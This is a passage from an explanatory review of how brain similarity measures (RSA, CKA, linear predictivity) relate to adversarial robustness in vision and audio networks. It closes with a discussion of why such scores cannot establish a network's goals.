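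A readout can be stable even when every neuron it uses is sensitive. Suppose a readout recognises dogs by averaging 400 neurons, and an attack of a given size can shift any one of them by 2 standard deviations. Suppose also that each neuron is sensitive to a different change to the image, at right angles to the others. An attack on a single neuron then moves the average by only 2/400, or 0.005. An attack on the average has to combine all 400 changes within the same size limit, so it moves the average by only 2/√400, or 0.1. A readout can also be sensitive when its neurons are stable. If it takes 100 times the difference between two neurons, it moves by 2 when the neurons shift by only 0.01 each in opposite directions.

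The protection in the example disappears if the neurons are all sensitive to the same change, because one attack then shifts them all. Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately, so their main results don't show how much the sensitive directions overlap. Spreading information over many units is also not enough by itself, since an ordinary ResNet50 has 2,048 units in its last layer before the classifier and is still easy to fool.

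Units in adversarially trained networks are nearly as sensitive as the IT sites, yet these networks withstand attacks much better than ordinary ones. An animal with neurons as sensitive as the IT sites could therefore be at least moderately robust.

The result suggests a limit to making networks robust by copying neurons. A network that copied IT perfectly, including its responses to slightly altered pictures, would have units much more stable than an ordinary ResNet50's, but probably no more stable than an adversarially trained network's. If primate vision is more robust than that, the network would also have to copy how the brain combines and reads out IT responses to match it. Standard recordings include no responses to altered pictures, so fine-tuning on them provides even less guidance.

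Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that if the brain spreads its code over a large population of neurons, similarity scores based on recordings of a few dozen or a few hundred may miss much of it. They call for larger recordings and more weight on comparisons of behaviour. The experiment has also come up in a debate about human values, although it measured only how 21 sites in one visual area responded to pictures.

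### Models of human fMRI with similar accuracy and different sensitivity

The hidden direction in the f and g example is hypothetical, but models of human fMRI responses have many like it. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used ridge regression to predict responses in three brain areas, which respond most to faces, bodies and scenes respectively, from the features of 14 pre-trained networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The scans came from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had all seen the same 1,000 photographs.

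The models predicted the brain responses about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty then searched for small changes to the photographs that would shift each model's prediction. Changes too small for people to notice in a pilot test often shifted the ordinary models' predictions greatly, but the adversarially trained models' predictions were much more stable. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect.

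*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, a related conference abstract by McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), reported a normalised variance across models of 0.002 for prediction accuracy and 0.025 for adversarial robustness, so robustness distinguished the models far better.

The models also differed in which changes affected them. For each model, McNeal and Ratan Murty found the pixel change that most strongly shifted its predictions, then applied that change to the others. Changes designed for one ordinary model had little effect on another. Changes designed for an adversarially trained model transferred better, especially to other adversarially trained models, though they still worked best on the model they were designed for. Comparing whole sets of sensitive directions showed the same pattern.

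McNeal and Ratan Murty suggest that the shared directions may be those that matter to the human visual system. Shared training could also explain them. The adversarially trained networks were all ResNet-50s trained with the same method at different strengths, whereas the ordinary networks varied widely in design. Also testing adversarially trained transformers would help separate the two explanations.

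When the researchers allowed larger changes, those generated with the adversarially trained models were meaningful. For instance, changes meant to raise the predicted response of the face area made part of the picture look more like a face. However, the researchers used brain data only to fit the models and check their accuracy, and did not scan anyone viewing the altered pictures. They also assumed that changes people can't see should barely affect brain responses. But IT sites responded to such changes in Guo and colleagues' experiment, so an accurate model of a neuron should be somewhat sensitive to them too. An fMRI voxel may be more stable because it averages over many neurons.

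Greater stability may reduce prediction accuracy. McNeal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the models less accurate at predicting brain responses, as *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI* had reported. The longer paper describes the accuracies as similar, so the loss was probably small.

Replacing ridge regression with a sparse mapping, which predicts each voxel from a small number of network units, improved the models' robustness by a median of up to 51 per cent while preserving their accuracy. Ridge regression gives nearly every unit some weight, including fragile ones that a sparse mapping can leave out. Some of the fragility therefore comes from how researchers map the network to the brain data, and a different mapping can reduce it without retraining the network.

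### Controlling neurons with synthesised images

If a model has the right directions, images designed with it should be able to control real neurons. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested this in face-selective parts of IT in two macaques. They fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to neural responses to 800 natural images, and the two models predicted responses to new natural images about equally well.

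For the five most reliable sites in each monkey, each model then generated 11 altered versions of each of ten photographs. The versions were designed to produce responses ranging from well below to well above the response to the original. The monkeys saw the altered images the next day. The table shows how well the recorded responses followed the intended ones.

| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
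|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1 | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Monkey 2 | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The researchers also made images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

An extension of the experiment makes it unlikely that this is limited to ResNet-50 or face-selective neurons. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes tests of ten pre-trained networks using recordings from V3, V4 and IT in five macaques. Apart from AlexNet, most of the networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer were consistently good at controlling the neurons. The images from these two networks emphasised shapes, while those from the other networks emphasised textures.

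In May 2026 the group (Wang, Prince and colleagues) proposed an explanation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that closely resembles the f and g example. They point out that natural images vary little in some features, particularly fine detail, so a regression can give those features badly wrong weights with little effect on its predictions. But when researchers use the model to design an image, they change each feature in proportion to its weight, so the wrong weights have a large effect on the image.

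Suppose a neuron's response is x₂, but the fitted model predicts x₂ + 3x₃. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 1 in natural images and x₃ has one of 0.01, the model's predictions correlate with the true responses at 0.9995. An image change of length 1 in the direction that most increases the model's prediction raises x₂ by 1/√10, or 0.32, and x₃ by 3/√10, or 0.95. The prediction rises by 0.32 + 3 × 0.95 ≈ 3.16, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.32, a tenth as much.

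The theory also explains why, in the group's larger experiment, some models that could not drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images from other models would drive them. In the example, the faulty model would make good predictions for images that another model had altered only along x₂.

These experiments provide some of the best evidence that adversarial training makes a network's features more brain-like, because the researchers showed the designed images to real animals. But the experiments didn't test tiny adversarial changes, so the results don't show how robust the neurons are. Reznik and colleagues also caution that images designed with a network can control neurons or human choices even if the network only partly matches the brain, so good control doesn't establish that the network categorizes images as people do.

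### The same effect in human hearing

The contrast between natural and synthesised stimuli is even sharper in hearing research. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared two versions of a network that recognises spoken words against background sounds, one of them adversarially trained. The two versions predicted human fMRI responses to natural sounds almost equally well. Their predictions for those sounds were nearly the same, so no recording of brain responses to the sounds could have shown a large difference between the models.

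Skrill and colleagues therefore synthesised sounds for which the two models made unrelated predictions. For each voxel, the loss pushed the covariance between the predictions towards zero while keeping each model's predictions highly variable, so that the brain responses would stand out from the scanner noise. The resulting sounds included speech-like audio, warbling tones and dense noise.

Six new volunteers then listened to both kinds of sound in a scanner. On the synthesised sounds, the adversarially trained model was slightly more accurate than on natural ones, while the ordinary model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In October 2026 the group released a fuller account, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026), which reports that the adversarially trained model did better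 in every auditory region tested.

The loss treated the two models alike, so it did not guarantee that the adversarially trained one would be more accurate. But the easiest way to make their predictions unrelated may have been to exploit features that strongly affect the ordinary model but not the brain. The ordinary model's near-zero accuracy therefore shows how badly it can fail on sounds chosen this way, and it might do much better on other unfamiliar sounds. The comparison also involves only one network design.

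The results are relevant to vision because vision researchers use the same kind of regression, and models fitted to predict V4 responses to natural pictures also do much worse on synthetic patterns. When two networks have nearly equal brain similarity scores on natural stimuli, comparing their predictions would show whether those stimuli could have distinguished them.

### Measuring sensitivity directly

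Two studies from 2026 replace or supplement similarity scores with measures of how far a representation moves when the input changes slightly. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, used no brain data. They trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them adversarially, and attacked each one. They measured how far an attack moved an image's internal representation, relative to the typical distance between the representations of two unaltered images, and checked whether the unaltered version was still among the attacked image's ten nearest neighbours.

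These measures could rank defences in the opposite order from robust accuracy. The networks that lost the least accuracy under the kind of attack they had trained on also had the representations that moved furthest. But the attacks were not equally strong. At the same nominal epsilon, one reduced an undefended network's accuracy by 23 percentage points and another by only 5.5. When networks faced the same attack, accuracy and geometry tended to agree. The study therefore supports testing all networks on the same attacks more than it supports replacing robust accuracy with geometry.

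The other measure, from Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, compares the directions in which two systems are sensitive. It starts from the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. A small change δ moves the representation by

√(δᵀJᵀJδ)

so the table JᵀJ describes the system's sensitivity in every direction. For f, this table has 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For g, the diagonal is 1, 1 and 10,000, with 100 in the two entries that link x₂ and x₃. The 10,000 immediately exposes the weakness that RSA, CKA and linear predictivity missed.

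Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average these tables over many images and compare the averages on a logarithmic scale. Their score is 1 if the two systems are equally sensitive in every direction. If one system's squared sensitivity is twice the other's in every direction, the score is about 0.5. But researchers have to choose which changes to include, and if they include only changes to x₁ and x₂, f and g score 1 again.

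Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested the approach on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using CIFAR-10 images and no brain data. They found small, smooth distortions that affected the two kinds of network differently, and the difference held for new images.

They also applied a version of the measure to recordings from mouse visual cortex, where the task was to match a recording to one from the same area in a different mouse. With six possible areas, the measure was correct 45.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28.8 per cent for CKA and 16.7 per cent for guessing. It was no better than CKA at matching recordings by their depth within V1.

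The mouse analysis compared brains only with other brains, so it doesn't show whether adversarially trained networks have more brain-like sensitivity. The mice also saw striped patterns at only six angles, 30 degrees apart. To compare a network with a brain on changes as small as those in an adversarial attack, researchers would need to record responses to many slightly altered versions of the same images, as Guo and colleagues did in IT.

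## How the choice of measure and analysis changes the score

A brain similarity score also depends on analysis choices, such as how the researcher rescales the recordings, and these choices can reverse a result. In April 2026, Leutenegger reported in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* that a network with random weights matched human V1 better than the same network after training. A later revision note withdraws that conclusion.

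The network had three convolutional layers, and training on CIFAR-10 brought it to 75 per cent accuracy. Leutenegger used RSA to compare its first layer with fMRI scans of three people who had seen 720 photographs of objects. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. The lower bound of the noise ceiling was 0.051, so the untrained network seemed to match V1 about as well as the data could show.

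The revision note cites a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a set of reasonable choices. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) combined four ways of scaling the network's units, three distances and three ways of normalising the voxels. Some of the 36 combinations are mathematically equivalent, which leaves 28 distinct analyses. The untrained network scored clearly higher than the trained one in five analyses and clearly lower in nine, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. The paper also repeated the comparison with eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained one's.

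| Analysis | Original data | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, voxel responses not normalised | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, voxels normalised over the whole experiment (the original choice) | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| RSA, voxels normalised within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| RSA, original choice plus standardised network units | −0.011 | −0.015 |
| RSA, original choice but with Euclidean distance | +0.023 | −0.005 |
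| Linear predictivity with ridge regression | −0.043 | −0.054 |

### How a shared baseline reversed the ranking

The original study used correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two images' patterns of activity. This distance is sensitive to differences between the voxels' average responses. Suppose four voxels have averages of 0, 0, 10 and 10 over all the images. Image A changes these responses by 1, −1, 1 and −1, and image B changes them by exactly the opposite amounts. The recorded patterns are

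A = (1, −1, 11, 9)

B = (−1, 1, 9, 11)

The voxel responses to the two images have a correlation of 96/104, or 0.92, so the images appear almost identical. If the researcher first subtracts each voxel's average across images, the correlation is −1 and the images appear as different as possible.

When the averages stay in, images that drive the whole area strongly all produce patterns close to the shared baseline, so the table of distances mostly reflects how strongly each image drives the area. Leutenegger found this effect in both the brain data and the networks, and it was stronger in the untrained network than in the trained one. The untrained network scored higher because response strength dominated its table of distances, as it dominated the brain's, even though the network was no better at predicting the strength of V1's response. Removing response strength from both tables turned the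 untrained network's lead of 0.116 in the Natural Scenes Dataset into a deficit of 0.009.

The original study normalised its voxels over all the scanning sessions together. Its 720 photographs came from a single session, whose average differed from the overall average, so a shared baseline remained. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the images were spread over 30 sessions, and the same procedure removed the baseline. Ridge regression avoids the problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel.

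A shared baseline doesn't fully explain the results, because it can't account for the untrained network's lead with Euclidean distance in the original data. Subtracting the same pattern from every image leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Leutenegger wrote down 88 predictions before running the analyses, and 24 of them failed. But the ridge result held in both data sets and for all eight people in the second.

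Neither network was a good model of V1. In the original data, each image's average brightness alone scored 0.054 with RSA, about the same as the untrained network. With ridge regression, a simple description of local brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than either network in both data sets.

Software errors can change rankings too. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (Leutenegger, 2026), a companion study on macaques, compared several learning rules. For two of them, the software left the networks in training mode during the test. Fixing this lowered one network's V1 score from 0.210 to 0.178, which moved it from ahead of the untrained network to level with it.

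### Different features that produce the same distances

RSA can also give a high score to two systems that respond to different features of an image. If every dog in an image set stands on grass and every aeroplane is in the sky, a network that responds only to backgrounds will group the pictures in much the same way as a brain area that responds only to objects.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built a simple case in which they knew exactly what each system computed. They described each object by two numbers and gave the systems different rules for how similar two objects x and y are:

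system 1: exp[−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)]

system 2: (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

System 1 compares objects by the distance between them, with σ setting the scale, while system 2 compares only their directions from the origin. For example, objects at (1, 1) and (5, 5) are far apart but lie in the same direction, so system 2 treats them as identical.

The same two systems were tested on two image sets. The first contained birds and bicycles, placed so that objects further apart also differed more in direction, and the systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. The second contained dogs and aeroplanes. In this set, objects further apart did not also differ more in direction, and the correlation was low.

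Dujmović and colleagues report that the same problem arises with monkey and human recordings. They argue that it is likely in practice because the images researchers use fall into nested categories, and many different features can reproduce that structure. Testing on held-out images doesn't solve the problem if those images contain the same coincidences. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) makes a similar case against linear predictivity, based on a controlled experiment with the IT recordings that Brain-Score uses.

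This could easily hide a link with robustness. Linsley and colleagues found that accurate networks often responded strongly to backgrounds. Such a network could score well on an image set where backgrounds and objects are correlated and still fail when the background changes.

### Changing CKA without changing what a network does

CKA has a different weakness, which is that a few unusual images can dominate it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens if someone copies a network's responses to *n* images and then moves the response to one image, x, further and further from the rest. The CKA between the original and the copy approaches

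[1 / (n − 1)] × [‖x‖² / (average ‖x‖² over all images)] × √D

where D is the effective number of dimensions in the responses. For a typical image among 10,000, with D = 100, the result is about 10/9,999, or 0.001. The two sets of responses are identical except for one image, yet CKA is almost zero. The next layer of a network can ignore the shift completely if its weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

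Moving a single image lowers CKA this much only if the shift is very large. A more realistic experiment took a network's responses to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and shifted those for one whole category in a direction that kept the categories separable. CKA again fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier could label more than 90 per cent of the images correctly from either the original or the shifted responses.

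Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The network's accuracy was 85.9 per cent before retraining, 85.5 per cent after they made all its layers as similar as possible according to CKA, and 85.4 per cent after they made them as different as possible. They could also make the chart of CKA between layers look like a Christmas tree or a goblin while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they examined one of the retrained networks, they found that it had pushed a group of images from a single category away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

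They say they don't want to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may never arise in practice. CKA is more likely to mislead when it is part of the training objective, as it was when Dapello and colleagues fine-tuned CORnet-S to match macaque IT. A network trained that way could in principle raise its score by changing how it represents a few influential images. The fine-tuned networks' more human-like mistakes are therefore better evidence of improved features than their higher CKA scores are.

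A further problem affects brain data in particular, because recordings usually cover few images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that ordinary CKA drifts towards 1, even for unrelated data, as the number of units grows relative to the number of images. For two tables of independent random noise with *n* images and p and q columns, it is roughly

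√[p × q / ((n + p) × (n + q))]

With 168 neurons and 2,048 network units, pure noise gets a CKA score of about 0.77 on 100 images and about 0.14 on 3,200 images. A debiased version of CKA corrects this bias by leaving out each image's similarity to itself, which is large whether or not the two systems have anything in common.

### High scores without the relevant information

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much a high similarity score guarantees. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as a monkey recording and adjusted the numbers until the score was close to 1. As the score rose, they checked whether a simple decoder could read from the table what the neurons encoded, such as the category of a pictured object. They used five data sets, including recordings from V4 and IT, and recordings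 from early visual areas of monkeys viewing textures.

In one data set, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the direction of moving dots. Tables optimised for CKA reached a score near 1 while still containing less information than the neurons about which feature the monkey was attending to. Plain linear regression without held-out data had the same problem, and testing on held-out conditions and penalising large weights did not always prevent it.

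CKA permits this because it weights each dimension of the activity by the square of its variance. Suppose one dimension has 90 per cent of the variance and another has 10 per cent. If random noise replaces the smaller one, CKA is still about

90² / (90² + 10²) ≈ 0.99

even if that dimension carried everything the animal needed for its choice. Small changes to an image can exploit such low-variance dimensions too, as in the example with f and g.

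No single threshold separates good scores from bad ones. The score at which the optimised table held nearly as much task information as the recordings depended on both the measure and the data set. For one data set, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. Angular Procrustes rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining angle. With this measure, a score above 0.5 was enough for one data set, but a score above 0.8 was needed for another.

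These experiments optimised a table of numbers, whereas a working network has to compute its responses from images, so they show what the measures allow but not how often real networks get high scores this way. The more immediate problem for real networks is that different measures give conflicting results. When Cloos and colleagues compared trained recurrent networks with two of the monkey data sets, the ranking of the networks changed with the measure. Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that conclusions about how well vision networks match brains also depend heavily on the measure. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common measures give conflicting results even on whether two networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

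### Testing the measures on a known answer

Nobody knows which network is closest to the brain, so it is hard to tell from real recordings which measure is right. A model-recovery test avoids this problem by replacing the brain with a known network. The researcher treats that network's responses as brain recordings, scores all the candidate networks against them, and checks whether the known network ranks first.

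In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran this test with CKA and linear predictivity. When the true design was among the candidates, CKA ranked it first, and linear predictivity identified most designs but not all. Results also depended on which images they used. The test is harder and more realistic when the true design is missing and the measure has to identify the candidates most closely related to it. In that case, CKA had trouble distinguishing convolutional networks from transformers, and linear predictivity did somewhat better. The simulated recordings contained no noise, so real data should be harder still.

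Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, included realistic noise but simulated people's odd-one-out choices among three pictures instead of brain activity. They fitted a linear transformation to the features of each of 20 vision networks to predict 4.5 million real choices. They then used each network in turn to generate artificial choices as inconsistent as people's, refitted all 20 networks to those choices, and compared how well each predicted them.

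| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the true network won |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Less than 20% |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. The errors were systematic, and one network, a ResNet-50 trained on captioned images, often scored highest when another network had generated the choices. Reducing every network to the same number of features did not help. The hardest networks to recover were those whose features had to change most during fitting, because the transformation had removed much of what made them distinctive.

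Less flexible fitting made the true network easier to identify but made all the networks less accurate at predicting real human choices. Avitan and Golan caution that the size of this trade-off may differ for brain recordings. However, linear predictivity uses a similarly flexible fit, and many of the studies of V1, V4 and IT compared networks with similar scores.

Choosing models by how well they predict neural activity can favour the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit was known. An automated search found models that predicted held-out activity extremely well but failed on unfamiliar stimuli. The search recovered the mechanism once it was restricted using information about how the neurons were connected.

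### The case for keeping the measures

A measure needs some flexibility because two monkeys don't have matching sets of neurons. If it required a neuron-by-neuron match, one monkey's IT would score badly as a model of another's. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose allowing only the strictest set of transformations that still maps one animal's responses accurately onto another's. A network then has to meet the same standard as another animal. This is a principled way to choose between a measure that ignores all stretching and one that ignores none, although it requires recordings from several animals.

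Under good conditions, CKA and RSA also work better than one might expect from the constructed failures. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), 10,000 images were enough for most versions of CKA to give stable comparisons between vision networks, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. Few brain data sets are that large. For RSA, Avitan and Golan cite Schütt and colleagues, who could tell which brain area a set of responses came from using realistic amounts of fMRI and calcium-imaging data.

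Another test of a measure is whether it separates networks that behave differently. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed best with comparisons of behaviour, while linear predictivity agreed only modestly. This partly offsets the evidence against CKA, but it doesn't show that CKA is the best choice for predicting robustness, because two networks can behave alike on ordinary images and differ greatly under adversarial attack.

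A shared baseline doesn't affect linear predictivity. This is a good reason to prefer it to uncentred RSA for V1, where a response to average contrast can easily outweigh everything else.

### Checks before relating a score to robustness

Anyone who wants to correlate brain similarity with robust accuracy should first score trivial image features, such as average brightness and local contrast, on the same recordings. If these features score as well as the networks, we can learn little about object recognition from differences between the networks' scores.

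The researcher should also run a model-recovery test for the property of interest. For robustness, this would mean generating artificial recordings from an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one of the same design, with as many neurons, images and repetitions as the real data, and adding realistic noise. If the score can't be used to identify which network produced which recordings, then failing to find a correlation between the score and robustness is uninformative. None of the large comparisons described so far reports such a test. It would be especially useful for natural images, because ordinary and adversarially trained networks often predict brain responses to them about equally well.

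The correlation should then hold under a different similarity measure. Comparing RSA with CKA is a weak test of this because many popular measures are closely related, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* explains. Comparing linear predictivity with debiased CKA would be a stronger test. When using RSA on fMRI data, researchers should normalise voxels within each session, centre the network's units and report whether either step changes the result. Recomputing scores with these steps on the five fMRI benchmarks used by Hoak and colleagues would show whether the scores' negative correlations with robust accuracy depend on the analysis.

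A second data set with different images would help rule out coincidences between features. Researchers should also choose their analysis before looking at robust accuracy. There are 28 defensible ways to compute a single V1 score, so a researcher who tries them all and reports the strongest correlation could find a link between brain similarity and robustness by chance.

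## What a similarity score can say about a network's goals

A brain similarity score that passes all of those checks still describes only how a network represents images. Inferring the network's goal, meaning what its choices tend to bring about, takes a further argument. Neuroscientists use a related argument to work out what a brain area is for. They train a network to recognise objects, find that it predicts IT responses, and infer that IT serves object recognition. This inference rests on the idea that networks predict brain data largely because they have learned a task that matters for behaviour, for which Storrs and colleagues cite Yamins and DiCarlo (2016).

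We can infer a task from a similarity score only if networks that learned other tasks predict inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well. If networks trained on many different tasks get the same score, we can't use it to tell which task IT serves, or to learn much about a network's purpose.

### Different training, similar scores

Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks, with between 8 and 201 layers, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The trained networks explained about 20 per cent of the explainable variance in human IT, and untrained versions about 12 per cent. Reweighting each network's features to fit the brain data raised these figures to 48 and 21 per cent. After training and reweighting, all nine networks matched IT about equally well. The same was true for V1, although V1 does not recognise objects by itself.

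All nine networks had learned the same task, so this comparison shows that architecture makes little difference but doesn't test the effect of the task. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) varied the task. They used 13 vision-only networks trained on unlabeled photographs, ten networks trained on images paired with text, and 16 language models that had never processed an image. They gave the language models five human-written captions in place of each of 1,000 photographs.

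They then used regression to predict the responses of four people and six macaques to the photographs. The table gives the average score for each kind of network, using its best layer.

| Brain area | Vision only | Vision and language | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human occipitotemporal cortex (a broad region that includes IT) | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
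| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

In the higher human areas, language models scored almost as well as networks given the photographs themselves. Conwell and colleagues conclude that language reflects regularities of the visual world that vision networks and primate brains also represent. The gap was larger in macaque IT, which shows that the kind of training still matters somewhat. The captions also helped the language models, because the people who wrote them had already recognised the objects. But this means that a system can score well without learning to recognise objects. A high score in these areas is therefore better evidence that a system represents what is in a scene than that it learned any particular task.

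Correctly inferring a network's task from a similarity score would still not establish its goal, because the same task can serve different goals. For example, recognising a snake helps some animals avoid it and others eat it.

### One representation, opposite choices

Two agents can share an encoder, as the household robots with the same vision layers did. Let the encoder turn an image x into a list of activities h(x). Each agent then computes a weighted sum of those activities and approaches what it sees if the sum is positive, or backs away if it is negative. The first agent uses the weights w and the second uses −w:

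first agent: w · h(x)

second agent: −w · h(x)

The agents make opposite choices about every image, but any brain similarity score computed from h is the same for both. In the four-image example from the start of this reference, the brain's response to an animal indoors was (2, 0), and its response to an outdoor scene without an animal was (0, 1). If h copies the brain and w is (3, −4), the first agent's sums are 6 and −4, so it approaches the animal and avoids the outdoor scene. The second agent does the reverse, and both have a perfect score under all three measures.

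Scoring the agents' outputs instead of their encoders doesn't solve this either, because changing the sign of an output is a reflection, and reflections leave linear predictivity, RSA and CKA unchanged. Decision variable correlation doesn't help because it fits a new readout to each system.

Two agents can also make identical choices and have different scores. Halving the activity of the first unit in the agent that copies the brain, and doubling that of its second, produces the network in the four-image example, so CKA falls from 1 to 0.47. If the readout also changes from (3, −4) to (6, −2), the sums stay the same for every image, including images nobody has tested. For the animal outdoors, the old sum was 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2 and the new one is 6 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 2.

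Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, whose output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

In a two-layer linear network, the weights W₁ turn the input into an internal representation, and the weights W₂ turn that representation into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but not the output. Braun and colleagues derived the complete set of weights that solve a given task and found that most of that set allows almost any representation. In one solution, the internal responses to a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, yet the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

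Linear predictivity ignores the stretching in the four-image example, but it still depends on more than the functions the networks compute. Braun and colleagues found that some networks predicted others poorly even though they computed the same function, because one kept task-irrelevant information that the other had discarded. Whether two networks kept such information affected the score more than whether they computed the same function.

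They found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 internal units that had learned to classify handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the units' responses to 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's answers on the whole training set.

Real networks are unlikely to contain elephants. Training often favours small weights, and Braun and colleagues show that certain minimum-size solutions have only one possible table of similarities between images, fixed by the training data. They also show that networks which tolerate noise in their weights must have representations of this kind. For such networks, RSA can say something about the task. (Tolerance of random noise in the input has no such effect, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁. That is one reason to expect robustness and representational similarity to come apart.)

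Even in this favourable case, RSA can't tell a goal from its opposite. For the solution with the smallest weights, the table of similarities is

XᵀVSVᵀX

where the columns of X are the inputs, and V and S come from decomposing the best linear map from inputs to targets into USVᵀ. If the trainer multiplies every target by −1, only U changes sign. U doesn't appear in the table, so a network that learned to seek certain things and one that learned to avoid them have identical similarities.

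### How much a score should change one's mind

The shared encoder proves that a score can't settle what a network's goal is. A score could still be weak evidence if networks with one kind of goal tended to have higher scores. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | the network has the goal) / P(evidence | it does not)

Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The numbers in the following table are invented to show the arithmetic. The last two columns give the probability that the network has some specified human-friendly goal, for starting probabilities of 50 and 10 per cent.

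| Invented evidence | Chance if it has the goal | Chance if not | Ratio | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, unrelated to goals | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| High score, slightly related to goals | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| Good choices in a test where the two kinds of network should differ | 90% | 15% | 6 | 86% | 40% |

Ten benchmarks run on the same vision layers are far from independent. Once the first has shown that the encoder resembles a brain, the others add little evidence about what the agent does with the encoder. If the ten results were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, their combined evidence would be about as strong as that from the behavioural test, since 1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2.

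For two agents with the same encoder, the ratio is exactly 1. Anyone who argues for a higher ratio has to explain why networks with human-friendly goals would develop more brain-like representations than other networks. The best available explanation concerns learning.

### Learning human values from human-like representations

If a network groups things as people do, it may need fewer examples to learn what people mean or want. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, modelled this as a teacher answering questions such as "is this object closer to A than to B?" Suppose the student's own representation gives the opposite answer a fraction ε of the time. Each answer then carries only

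1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. At ε = 0.1 this is about 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers as a perfectly matched one. At ε = 0.5 it is zero and the student learns nothing. Beyond that it rises again, because a student who is usually wrong can reverse every answer.

The theory predicts a U-shaped relationship between how closely a network's similarities match people's and how well it learns from a few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found one in 491 vision networks. They measured how well each network's similarities matched 425,000 human judgements, then trained a classifier on its features with a few examples per category. Networks with the most human-like similarities learned best, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The match to people predicted about 20 per cent of the variance in learning from a single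 example. However, all the networks in one family of transformers, BEiT, matched people very poorly and still learned well, so some of the pattern may come from differences between families.

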